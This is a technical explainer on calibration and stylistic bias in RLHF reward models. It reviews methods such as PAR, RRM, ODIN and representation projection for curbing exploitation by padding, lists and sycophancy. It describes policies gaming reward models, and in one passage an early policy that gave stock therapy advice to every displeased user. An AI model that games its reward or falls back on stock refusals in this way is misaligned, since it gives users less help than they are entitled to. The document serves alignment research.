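Researchers usually check calibration on comparisons that were not used in training. They convert each pair's score gap into a probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, group pairs with similar probabilities, and count how often people chose that answer in each group. A reliability curve plots the observed share against the predicted one. The curve follows the diagonal if the model is calibrated and runs below it if the model is overconfident.

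Here is an invented example with 1,000 comparisons:

| Score gap | Pairs | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 500 | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| 1.1 | 300 | 75% | 63% | 12 |
| 2.2 | 200 | 90% | 75% | 15 |

Expected calibration error is the average of the last column, weighted by the number of pairs:

0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 15 = 9.1 points

Ranking accuracy, the share of all pairs in which people preferred the higher-scoring answer, is 61.4% here. Halving every score changes the predictions to 55%, 63% and 75% and almost eliminates the calibration error. But the accuracy stays at 61.4%, because halving the scores doesn't change which answer in each pair scores higher.

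A reward model can also be well calibrated and nearly useless. Suppose answers with lists beat answers without them 70% of the time, and a reward model gives every answer with a list 0.85 points and every other answer 0. When only one answer has a list, the model predicts a 70% chance that it wins. Otherwise it predicts 50% for each answer. These predictions are right on average, but the scores don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

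### Calibration depends on which answers are compared

Suppose lists win 70% of comparisons in the preference data only because the answers with lists also have better content. The reward model learns a 0.85-point bonus for lists, and its prediction of 70% is correct on held-out comparisons. The policy then learns to reformat its answers as lists without changing the content. People have no preference between the two versions, so each wins half the time. The reward model still predicts 70% for the list, which is now wrong by 20 percentage points, although none of its weights have changed.

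Whether a reward model is calibrated therefore depends on the distribution of answers it scores. The regression described earlier had the same weakness. Its scores matched the average quality of answers in the data but overstated how much adding style improves an answer.

Training also makes the second kind of pair more common. With β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.85 multiplies the odds of a list by about 4,800, so a policy that used lists in 10% of its answers would then use them in 99.8%. Most of those lists would contain what the policy would otherwise have written as plain text.

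#### Errors that cancel in the average

A reward model can overrate a style and still have a good reliability curve on ordinary comparisons. Suppose it gives every list a bonus of 0.5 points. When a list and a plain answer score 0.85 points apart, the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring one 70% of the time. If the list scores higher, the gap without the bonus is only 0.35, and people choose the list 59% of the time. If the plain answer scores higher, the gap without the bonus is 1.35, and people choose the plain answer 79% of the time. If each case makes up half of the pairs, people agree with the model 69% of the time, one percentage point below its prediction.

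A researcher would expose this bias by drawing one calibration curve for pairs in which the list scored higher and another for pairs in which the plain answer did. Separate curves would not expose the bias in the previous example, where lists won 70% of the comparisons in the data. To find that bias, the researcher has to collect human votes on counterfactual pairs and compare them with the probabilities that the score gaps imply.

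### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

Bai and colleagues held back 35% of their comparisons so that they would have enough pairs to draw reliability curves for their reward models. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident, since people agreed with them a little more often than the score gaps implied. The researchers conclude that a policy's reward should predict how often people prefer it, provided its answers resemble the data and score within the range they tested. Reinforcement learning tends to violate both conditions.

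The reward models were less accurate when both answers in a pair scored highly. Bai and colleagues suggest that this is because good answers are harder to tell apart, the data contains fewer of them, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. The last reason would lower accuracy even in a calibrated model, which predicts about 50% when two answers score almost the same and should be right about half the time. They also cite their reliability curves as evidence that calibration gets worse at high scores, but those curves group pairs by the difference between the two scores, not by how high both scores are.

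Bai and colleagues' training experiments are better evidence. In these experiments, a policy's scores on two separately trained reward models eventually diverged. The team tested reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the larger ones were more robust.

They also had crowdworkers compare versions of the policy from different stages of training. The policy improved significantly, but by less than its reward scores predicted. Bai and colleagues consider three reasons:

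- The conversations were different. During training, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. In the test, crowdworkers talked to the policies being compared, which wrote every reply.
- Score gaps may not add up. If A scores 2 points more than B, and B scores 2 points more than C, the formula predicts that A beats C 98% of the time. That can be too high even if 88% is right for A against B and for B against C.
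- The reward model may overrate the trained policy's answers.

When the researchers scored the crowdworkers' own conversations, the predictions came considerably closer to the human results. Much of the apparent miscalibration therefore came from the change in conversations, and not necessarily from the policy exploiting the reward model. The researchers then counted only which answer the reward model scored higher in each comparison, ignoring by how much. This made little difference to the remaining error. The reward model favoured the trained policy in too many comparisons, and shrinking its scores would not have changed that.

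#### The same advice for every sensitive question

An earlier policy from the same project recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Its harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were well within the range.

Bai and colleagues trace this to how they collected the data. In conversations about harmful requests, they had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful answer, and the conversation continued from that answer. The data therefore had many examples of what to avoid but few sophisticated responses to harmful requests, such as explanations of why the request is harmful. A stock refusal was enough for a very high score. They partly solved the problem by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

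#### Collecting new comparisons

Bai and colleagues believe reward models fail at high scores because the data contains too few high-scoring answers. They therefore spent about five weeks collecting new comparisons of answers from their latest policies. Roughly once a week, they added these comparisons to the old data, trained new reward models and used them to train new policies. Since reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, they deployed several versions of the policy at once.

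The final reward model chose the preferred answer in 74% of test comparisons from the original model, 70% of those collected with best-of-n sampling and 67% of those from the trained policies. Good answers were still harder to rank, even though the training data included examples of them.

To check that the benefit didn't come just from having more data, the researchers trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons from the original model and another using the same number drawn equally from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that collecting new data improves the policy. The researchers hypothesize that it also improves calibration at high scores, but this experiment doesn't test that directly.

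New comparisons may not correct a style that the policy already uses everywhere. If nearly every answer contains a list, both answers in most new pairs will have one, and the votes will provide almost no information about whether lists help. Deploying older versions of the policy alongside the latest one produces some pairs in which only one answer has a list, though those answers will probably differ in content too.

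### Limiting the reward

Instead of improving the reward model, developers can change how its score becomes a reward. Bai and colleagues used the raw score but remark that there is no good reason to do so. Fu and colleagues propose passing it through the sigmoid function:

reward = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

Here y_ref is an answer from the reference policy to the same prompt. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference answer, so the researchers call the method Preference as Reward (PAR). By default they average over ten reference answers, but one works about as well.

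The reward lies between 0 and 1, and it rises more slowly as the score increases. In the bread example, with the plain answer as the reference, padding raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.88. If the policy's answer scored 4 points more than the reference before padding, the same padding would raise the reward only from 0.982 to 0.998. The incentive to pad would then be about 25 times smaller, but the padded answer would still get the higher reward.

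A small incentive can still matter if the KL penalty is weak. Fu and colleagues' default β is 0.005. Dividing the remaining gain of 0.016 by 0.005 gives about 3.1, so the optimal policy would multiply the odds of padding by e^3.1, or about 22. PAR can therefore protect against padding only if training stops before the policy reaches that optimum.

Fu and colleagues think PAR works mainly by stabilising the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward. Very large rewards are hard to predict, and bad predictions lead to erratic changes in the policy. The critic's loss was more stable with PAR, which is better evidence for this explanation than the paper's proof of an upper limit on the variance of the quantity the critic predicts. With the paper's own settings, that limit is one million, which is too loose to explain much.

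#### Results with a small Gemma model

The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch, and DeepSeek-V3 judged the results. The table shows some of the methods. MT-Bench is a test of two-turn conversations scored from 0 to 10.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model, corrected for length | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 899 | 4.6 |
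| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.9 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation from the running mean | 0% | 3,096 | 1.3 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.8 |
| Score rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.9 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.1 |

Clipping may have failed because its limits depend on the running mean, so they rise with the scores. PAR did only slightly better than rescaling after one epoch, but in a second epoch PAR's win rate held steady while rescaling's declined. Fu and colleagues say that PAR mainly gives developers a longer period in which they can safely stop training, and that it does little to improve the best policy reached during training.

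The model trained with PAR still wrote answers about a third longer than the starting model's, and the win rate doesn't show how much of the extra text was useful.

#### High scores and actual win rates

Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's average preference for the policy's answers with the win rate DeepSeek-V3 gave those answers. The two rose together at first, but the relationship weakened once the preference exceeded about 0.8. For a single pair, a preference of 0.8 corresponds to a score gap of only 1.4 points, less than the padded answer's advantage in the bread example, so scores can become unreliable well before they look extreme.

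PAR leaves predictions above 0.8 uncorrected. If the true win rate is 75% and the reward model predicts 95%, the reward is still 0.95. PAR only reduces how much the policy gains by going from 0.95 to 0.99. The judge is also a language model with its own stylistic biases, so this result measures agreement between two models, not calibration with people.

In a small human check, two of the researchers judged 200 pairs from a different PAR experiment, which used Anthropic's helpfulness data and GPT-5-nano as the judge. One preferred the policy's answer 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%. Each agreed with the judge on about 75% of pairs, and they agreed with each other on 78%.

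#### Where PAR helped less

On the same helpfulness data, PPO with the raw score collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, while PAR remained stable. The raw score caused no collapse on a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base. With another algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the raw score did slightly better than PAR on this model, with a final win rate of about 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's earlier training on reasoning makes it less sensitive to the form of the reward.

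PAR generally mattered less with GRPO, perhaps because GRPO has no critic. GRPO also compares several answers to the same prompt and divides their rewards by the standard deviation within the group. If all the answers score highly, PAR squeezes their rewards close together, and this division spreads them out again. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate under GRPO fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score. With PAR it ended at about 62%, while DPO reached about 74%.

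### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

PAR makes the policy less sensitive to differences between high scores. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025; ICLR 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead try to make those differences more accurate. They first calculate how much damage a reward model's errors do in different parts of its score range.

They express an answer's true quality as its rank among the reference policy's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The reward model's scores also run evenly from 0 to 1 but may put the answers in the wrong order. By the formula for the optimal policy, the average true quality after training is

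∫ q(u) · e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du

where both integrals run from 0 to 1 and q(u) is the true quality of an answer with score u. Because quality is a rank, this average is also the policy's win rate against the reference policy.

At β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores receives 63% of the weight and the bottom half less than 1%. With a perfect reward model, the policy wins 90% of the time, and it still wins about 90% of the time if the reward model reverses the order of the worst half of the answers. If the reward model reverses the best half instead, the policy wins only about 60% of the time. The KL divergence is about 1.3 nats in all three cases, so we can't use it to tell which policy is worse.

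The calculation assumes that answers of equal quality get equal scores, so it leaves out style exploitation. A reward model that prefers a padded answer to an equally good plain one breaks that assumption. The exponential weight still applies, because it is part of the general formula and depends on an answer's score, not its quality. Errors therefore matter most among high-scoring answers, including mediocre ones that score highly because of their style.

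#### Rubrics that separate two good answers

High-quality answers are rare in the reference policy's output, so Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. A conventional reward model trained on these answers may learn superficial features of the stronger models. Zhang and colleagues used rubrics instead, reasoning that written criteria can exclude style.

GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric for each prompt, then looked at two good answers and added criteria to distinguish them. For a question about a patient with serious symptoms, two answers had tied until GPT-4.1 added a requirement to mention urgent imaging, which only one of them met. The researchers repeated this with different sets of answers and trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting rubrics. The first two columns of results in the table show how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's preference between two answers. The other two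 columns show how well the trained model did on health questions.

| Answers used to refine the rubric | Accuracy on pairs from a stronger model | Accuracy on pairs from a weaker model | Policy's win rate on health questions | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair of good answers | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair of better answers | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
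| Four pairs of better answers | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs of better answers from varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, a fully trained version of the same model, so a figure below 50% can still be a large improvement. In longer runs, policies trained on the simpler rubrics peaked early and then got worse. The most refined rubrics delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

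The accuracy figures count ties as errors, which is why they can be below 50%. Extra criteria break ties, so part of the increase may come from having fewer ties rather than from correcting wrong rankings. The last rubric produced the best policy despite being slightly less accurate than the one above it on pairs from the stronger model. Accuracy on good answers seems to matter, but it doesn't fully predict how good the policy will be.

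GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both so that a mismatch between two judges couldn't affect the comparison. But any format that GPT-4.1 tends to rate highly could then earn credit in both training and testing. This bias is less likely to explain the whole improvement, because there were also gains on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by experts.

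These experiments test ranking accuracy, not calibration, because a rubric score doesn't imply a preference probability. They are relevant because a reward model can be calibrated on good answers by predicting about 50% for every pair of them. Training on those scores wouldn't make a policy more likely to produce the better answer.

### Keeping scores from spreading too far

A reward model can become overconfident before anyone trains a policy on it. Under Bradley-Terry, a correctly ranked pair adds 0.13 to the loss when its two scores differ by 2, and 0.02 when they differ by 4. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by widening the score gap on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

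*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines how this happens inside the network. The final layer computes the score from a list of numbers called the hidden state, which represents the prompt and answer. The final layer's weights hardly grew during training, so wider gaps between scores had to come from larger differences between hidden states. Those differences grew and became more right-skewed, though the scores themselves may not have. Hong and colleagues argue that the growing spread in the size of the hidden states makes reward models unreliable on new data.

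Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ · (average of all scores in the batch)²

A batch is the group of comparisons that the model processes at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If one answer in a batch of eight scores 16 and the others score 0, the average is 2 and the penalty is 4λ. If another answer scores −16 instead of 0, the average and the penalty are both 0. The formula therefore discourages averages far from zero, but it doesn't penalize large scores that cancel out. Hong and colleagues nevertheless found that the sizes of the hidden states varied less with the penalty than without it.

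They then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models and used them to train a small Qwen model. With the penalty, the Qwen model's answers on AlpacaEval were 40% shorter and its win rate was 7% higher. Because the penalty has no term for length, this result suggests that some padding comes from a general fault in how reward models learn.

A simpler possible explanation for the shorter answers is weaker training pressure. If the penalty also reduces the gaps between scores, it has the same effect as a larger β, and the policy changes less. Comparing the two policies at the same KL divergence would help to separate the explanations.

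In their more controlled experiments, Hong and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM as the source of truth. ArmoRM strongly favours bold text, so those experiments can't reveal an excessive preference for bold text. The benefit of such penalties may also depend on the setup. *BaseReward* (2025), which trains reward models for images and text, tested a similar penalty on the sum of the two scores in each pair but left it out of the default method.

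### Rescaling the scores

The simplest way to correct overconfidence is to divide every score by the same number, chosen to make the predictions fit held-out comparisons. In the invented example at the start, that number was 2. Rescaling also gives β a more consistent meaning across reward models, because calibrating them on the same comparisons puts their scores on the same scale.

Rescaling the scores doesn't remove a stylistic bias. In the earlier bread example with a rare, insightful answer, at β = 0.5 about 85% of the optimal policy's answers are padded and about one in 200 is insightful. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, so 45% are padded, but only one in 3,000 is insightful. The policy pads less because it responds less to every difference in score, including the useful ones. Best-of-n sampling wouldn't change, since the same answer would still have the highest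 score.

The same limit applies to any correction that uses only the score and keeps scores in the same order, including PAR's sigmoid. A padded answer that outscored a plain answer with the same content will still outscore it after the correction. Reversing that order requires an estimate of how much of the score comes from the padding, which the score alone doesn't provide.

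## Removing a style preference from the reward model

To remove the effect of padding from a score, a developer needs information about padding from a source other than the score. The developer can rearrange the training data so that padding no longer predicts the winner, measure each answer's length directly, or examine how the reward model represents padding internally. Existing methods of these kinds differ greatly in how much the developer has to know about the bias in advance.

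### Adding answers from other prompts

Retraining on counterfactual pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, requires new pairs for every style. In *RRM* ("robust reward model"), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) reuse the existing comparisons and don't specify any style. They point out that both answers in an ordinary comparison address the prompt, so a reward model can often predict the winner while ignoring the prompt. For example, if the longer answer wins 80% of the time, a model that only counts tokens can predict the winner with 80% accuracy.

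They therefore add comparisons that contain answers to other prompts, and label them by two rules:

- An answer to the prompt beats an answer to a different prompt.
- Two answers to different prompts tie.

Suppose a plain answer lost to a bulleted one on a prompt about bread. A new comparison might keep the prompt but pair the plain answer with a bulleted answer about tax that won its own comparison. The plain answer now wins because it is about bread, and the bulleted answer loses. Another comparison might pair the bread prompt with two answers about tax, one bulleted and one plain, which tie because neither helps with bread.

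Each original comparison yields eight new ones under the first rule and six ties. Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 comparisons, so they kept only the new comparisons that an ordinary reward model got substantially wrong. The final training set had 2.4 million comparisons.

RRM raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. In best-of-64 sampling, the average length of the selected answers fell from 2,992 to 1,770 characters, and their length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. Liu and colleagues also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the winning answers used for training. RRM then favoured answers that began with the phrase less than an ordinary reward model did.

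The known drawback is in reasoning, where accuracy fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that style matters less in maths and code, which would explain why removing the preference would help little there, but not why accuracy fell.

They also argue, with a short proof, that the added pairs remove the influence of style on the label. But the original comparisons stay in the training set, where style still predicts the winner. A reward model could learn to add 6 points for being on topic and still add 0.64 for bullet points. It would rank a plain answer about bread far above a bulleted one about tax, and the bullet bonus would add only about 0.002 to the loss on that pair. The ties do penalise such a bonus, but leaving them out hardly changed the results. The method may work anyway because the filter selects pairs that the first reward model got wrong, including those where style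 outweighed relevance.

RRM assumes that anything annotators like regardless of the prompt is spurious. This is roughly true of length and bold text, but not of clear writing, which helps on every prompt. Sycophantic agreement is spurious but depends on the prompt, because an answer can only agree with something the user wrote. Flattery addressed to a different user is off topic, so the reward model learns little about sycophancy from the comparisons RRM adds.

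*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes methods such as RRM, which weaken the influence of spurious features, from those that strengthen the influence of features that ought to matter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes a related method that starts from quality instead of style. A language model names the attributes of a good answer, and the researchers create pairs of answers that differ in one of those attributes. They also add pairs that differ mainly in style and label them as ties. The method doesn't require a list of styles, but it depends on the language model naming the right attributes.

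### Separate outputs for length and quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, change the reward model's final layer so that it returns two numbers, one for quality and one for length. During training, the sum of the two has to predict people's choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. An additional loss pushes length out of the quality score and into the length score:

|correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length)

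Another term keeps the two outputs' weights perpendicular, so that they draw on different parts of the representation. After training, the researchers discard the length output and train the policy on quality alone. If the padded answer about bread scored 1.2 for quality and 1.8 for length, and the plain one scored 1 for quality and 0 for length, the extra reward for padding would fall from 2 points to 0.2.

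Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 22,000 comparisons. Its quality score had a correlation of −0.03 with length, and the model was nearly as accurate as an ordinary reward model. When GPT-4 compared answers of similar length, policies trained on this score beat those trained on an ordinary one, at least for answers averaging 210 tokens or more. They did so even though the ordinary policies were trained with a length penalty and clipped rewards, which needed careful tuning. Eight students who judged a sample of the answers also preferred those from the new policies.

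A correlation near zero didn't mean that the length bias was gone:

| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Preferred answer is longer | Rejected answer is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

People chose the longer answer in 66% of these comparisons. The accuracies imply that the ordinary reward model chose it about 78% of the time and ODIN about 73%, still more often than people did.

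One possible reason is that the loss computes the correlation over answers to many different prompts. Suppose answers of 100 and 200 tokens to one prompt score 1 and 2, while answers of 300 and 400 tokens to another prompt score 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation across all four is zero, but on each prompt the longer answer scores one point higher. A policy chooses only between answers to the same prompt, so it would still learn to write longer ones.

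### Subtracting the length trend from finished scores

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model alone and correct its scores. They estimate the average score at each length, then subtract the part of a score gap that the difference in length would predict:

corrected gap = r(A) − r(B) − [t(length of A) − t(length of B)]

Here t is the estimated trend. Its value at a given length comes from fitting a straight line to the scores of answers of similar length, with the most weight on those closest in length. The fit is then repeated with less weight on outliers.

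In the bread example, the padded answer scores 3 and the plain one 1. Suppose answers as long as the padded one average 2.1, and answers as short as the plain one average 0.4. The length trend then accounts for 1.7 of the 2-point gap. Subtracting it leaves a gap of 0.3 and lowers the predicted chance that people prefer the padded answer from 88% to 57%. The remaining gap might come from the praise or the bullet points, which would need separate corrections.

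The method needs only a batch of scored answers and their lengths, and it can correct 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, it raised the average RewardBench score by 3.11 points. The correction was largest for strongly biased models, whereas a fixed penalty per character subtracts the same amount whether or not a reward model is biased towards length. Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to label comparisons for DPO, and the length-controlled win rate improved in all four combinations of policy and reward model they tried.

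The method relies on the assumption that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. If longer answers are better on average, it subtracts credit they deserve. In the earlier regression, answers with one extra standard deviation of style scored 0.30 higher on average, but the style itself added only 0.16 to the score. Subtracting the whole trend would turn a bonus of 0.16 for harmless padding into a penalty of 0.14.

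The trend also pools answers to different prompts. In the four-answer example, a line fitted to all four scores is flat, so subtracting it would leave the longer answers' one-point advantage unchanged.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, object that many corrections assume a linear relationship between length and reward. In their reward models, scores rose steadily with length among short answers, then levelled off, and sometimes fell slightly for very long ones. A score can have no linear correlation with length and still follow a curve like this. Zhao and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then train the reward model to be uncorrelated with those predictions, alternating between the two every eight steps. Their objection applies to ODIN and to fixed penalties. They also apply it to Huang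 and colleagues' method, but that method uses a series of short local lines, which can follow a curve quite well.

### Removing a direction from the internal representation

A reward model's final layer usually computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state that represents the prompt and answer. *One Bias After Another* looks for a direction in the hidden state that corresponds to a bias and removes that direction.

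The researchers take two sets of answers that differ in one feature, such as verbose and concise correct solutions. They average the hidden states of each set and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to a length of 1, this difference of means is the direction p. They then remove each hidden state's component along p:

h_new = h − α(p · h)p

When α is 1, the usual setting, the projection removes everything along p. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, (4, 2) for a padded answer and (1, 2) for a plain one, and the final layer's weights are (0.5, 1), so the scores are 4 and 2.5. The direction from plain to padded is (1, 0), and removing it turns both hidden states into (0, 2), which scores 2. Nothing else is lost because the first number represents only padding. If it also carried information about correctness, the projection would remove that too.

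The experiments used five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family: one with 8 billion parameters built on Llama, and two built on Qwen, with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The Skywork model built on Llama led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from AllenAI, and the fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa.

#### Length, hedging and position

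The length test uses school maths problems. Each problem has a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a verbose version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is concise or verbose. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise, but usually preferred it when it was verbose. Several newer models had the opposite bias, the overcorrection against verbosity mentioned earlier. Removing the length direction narrowed the gap between the concise and verbose results in both cases.

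The same projection can correct opposite biases because it removes the length component whether the final layer gives it a positive or a negative weight. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, but the correlation for the Llama-based Skywork model rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31.

The researchers also measured the correlation within each prompt, which matters more for a policy. When the reward models chose among 64 answers, the average size of this correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval prompts, a better result than Huang and colleagues' correction gave. The length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five reward models. For this test, the researchers computed new directions from AlpacaEval answers instead of reusing those from the maths problems, so a direction found on one kind of question may not be the best one for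 another.

To test hedging, the researchers compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". Hedging the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Removing the hedging direction made hedged correct answers lose less often. The models then preferred plain statements on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged statements where they had not. Removing the direction thus revealed some information about the models' own uncertainty that their general bias against hedging had hidden.

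A related experiment shows that the projection can also remove useful information. The researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to the correct answer to each question and recorded which label the reward model preferred. A well-calibrated reward model should prefer higher confidence on questions where it ranks the correct answer first, so they measured how closely the two were related:

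| Correlation between preferred confidence label and ranking the correct answer first | Before | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The full projection doubled the correlation for the larger Qwen model but cut it by more than half for both Llama models. A developer would have to choose α separately for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

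The reward models also favoured answers in particular positions. Moving the correct option in multiple-choice questions made their results vary by 2% to 28%, depending on the model. DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option. The projection substantially reduced the variation in three of the five models.

The loss in general accuracy was small. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when the researchers removed the length direction, the position direction or all the directions together, and did not change when they removed only the hedging direction. They describe this as statistically no worse than before, but their test allows a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

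#### Agreement and model-specific style

To measure sycophancy, the researchers used only questions that the reward model answered correctly by itself. They then added a user's suggestion to the prompt, sometimes right and sometimes wrong:

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong user | Sided with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
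| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The reward model could already identify the correct answer, so any agreement with a wrong user was an error. The projection could not reduce these errors without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. A fixed penalty for agreement has the same limitation.

The researchers also consider model-specific style too complex for a linear correction. They measured it by comparing the probability that each of ten language models assigned to an answer with the median for the other nine. If Qwen assigns an answer an unusually high probability, for example, the answer is probably written in Qwen's style. These measures correlated weakly with reward. The researchers argue that such a style is mixed up with content and depends on the prompt, so a single direction is unlikely to capture it.

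### Switching off individual features

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to separate style from content more finely with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, including one they found for the double asterisks that mark bold text.

GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of answers, one formatted and one plain, with the same words in each pair. Sun and colleagues ran these through a reward model, looked for features that were consistently more active in the formatted versions, and chose the top ten. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, their method sets these features to zero, rebuilds the hidden state from the remaining features, and runs the rest of the network as usual.

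Most of the formatting features were in the network's second to fourth layers. This was convenient because the autoencoders Sun and colleagues used reconstructed the reward models' hidden states well only in the first ten layers. Other researchers had trained the autoencoders on the original Llama model, and preference training had apparently changed the later layers too much.

They tested six Llama reward models on RM-Bench, which has an easy set where the correct answer is better formatted, a hard set where the wrong answer is, and a normal set where the formatting is the same:

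| Average accuracy on RM-Bench | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| After switching off ten features | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |

A reward model that ignored formatting should score about the same on all three sets, provided the questions are otherwise equally difficult. The drop on the easy set is therefore mostly a loss of points the model had gained from its preference for formatting. The gap between the easy and hard sets fell from about 42 points to 30, so most of that preference remained.

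Sun and colleagues conclude that an autoencoder is necessary, because a simpler method failed. When they subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain hidden states from the hidden state of every answer, accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. For the Skywork model, accuracy dropped from 89% to 21% on the easy set and rose from 47% to 82% on the hard set, which means the model had started to prefer plain text.

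Sun and colleagues subtract the same amount of the feature from every answer, including plain ones, whereas the projection in *One Bias After Another* removes more from answers that have more of it. At a linear final layer, subtracting a constant would not change the score gap between two answers. In earlier layers, it can push every hidden state outside its usual range. The failure therefore shows that this subtraction doesn't work, but not that sparse features are necessary.

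The features also have to suit the reward model. Sun and colleagues took the ten features they found in the Skywork model and switched them off in five others. In the Tulu reward model, accuracy rose from 34% to 62% on the hard set but fell from 74% to 63% on the normal set, where formatting can't favour either answer. With features selected for Tulu itself, accuracy on the normal set hardly changed. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu may use some of the Skywork features to judge clarity or structure.

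### Choosing which biases to correct

SteerRM and the projection both require someone to choose which bias to correct. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) prepare several corrections in advance and select among them for each new set of answers. The corrections cover attributes that include length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use.

They first train an encoder similar to a sparse autoencoder, with one output reserved for each attribute. For length, differences in word count and pairs of lengthened and shortened answers teach the output what to track. They then calculate how the hidden state varies with that output, which gives a direction C, and edit the final layer's weights w:

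w_new = w − λ · (w · C) / (C · C) · C

If λ is 1 and C is the difference-of-means direction, this gives the same scores as the full projection in *One Bias After Another*, because removing a direction from the weights changes a weighted sum in the same way as removing it from the hidden state. BiasReducer differs in how it finds the direction and in choosing a separate λ for each attribute. It selects the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary comparisons by more than a fixed amount.

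To decide which edits to use on new answers, the method ranks each attribute by how strongly the scores vary with it and by how much its edit would change the scores. It adds the two ranks and applies one edit or combines several. This step needs no preference labels. With 100 examples, the method made the same selection as with the full set 89% of the time.

The combined edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3 points on the hard set of RM-Bench, 18.0 points on a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons where style conflicts with people's choices, and 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias. Further training with the RRM procedure raised it by 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points on the same three tests. Selecting edits for each dataset didn't always help. On RM-Bench, the best single edit from the original training data did slightly better than a single edit selected for that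 benchmark.

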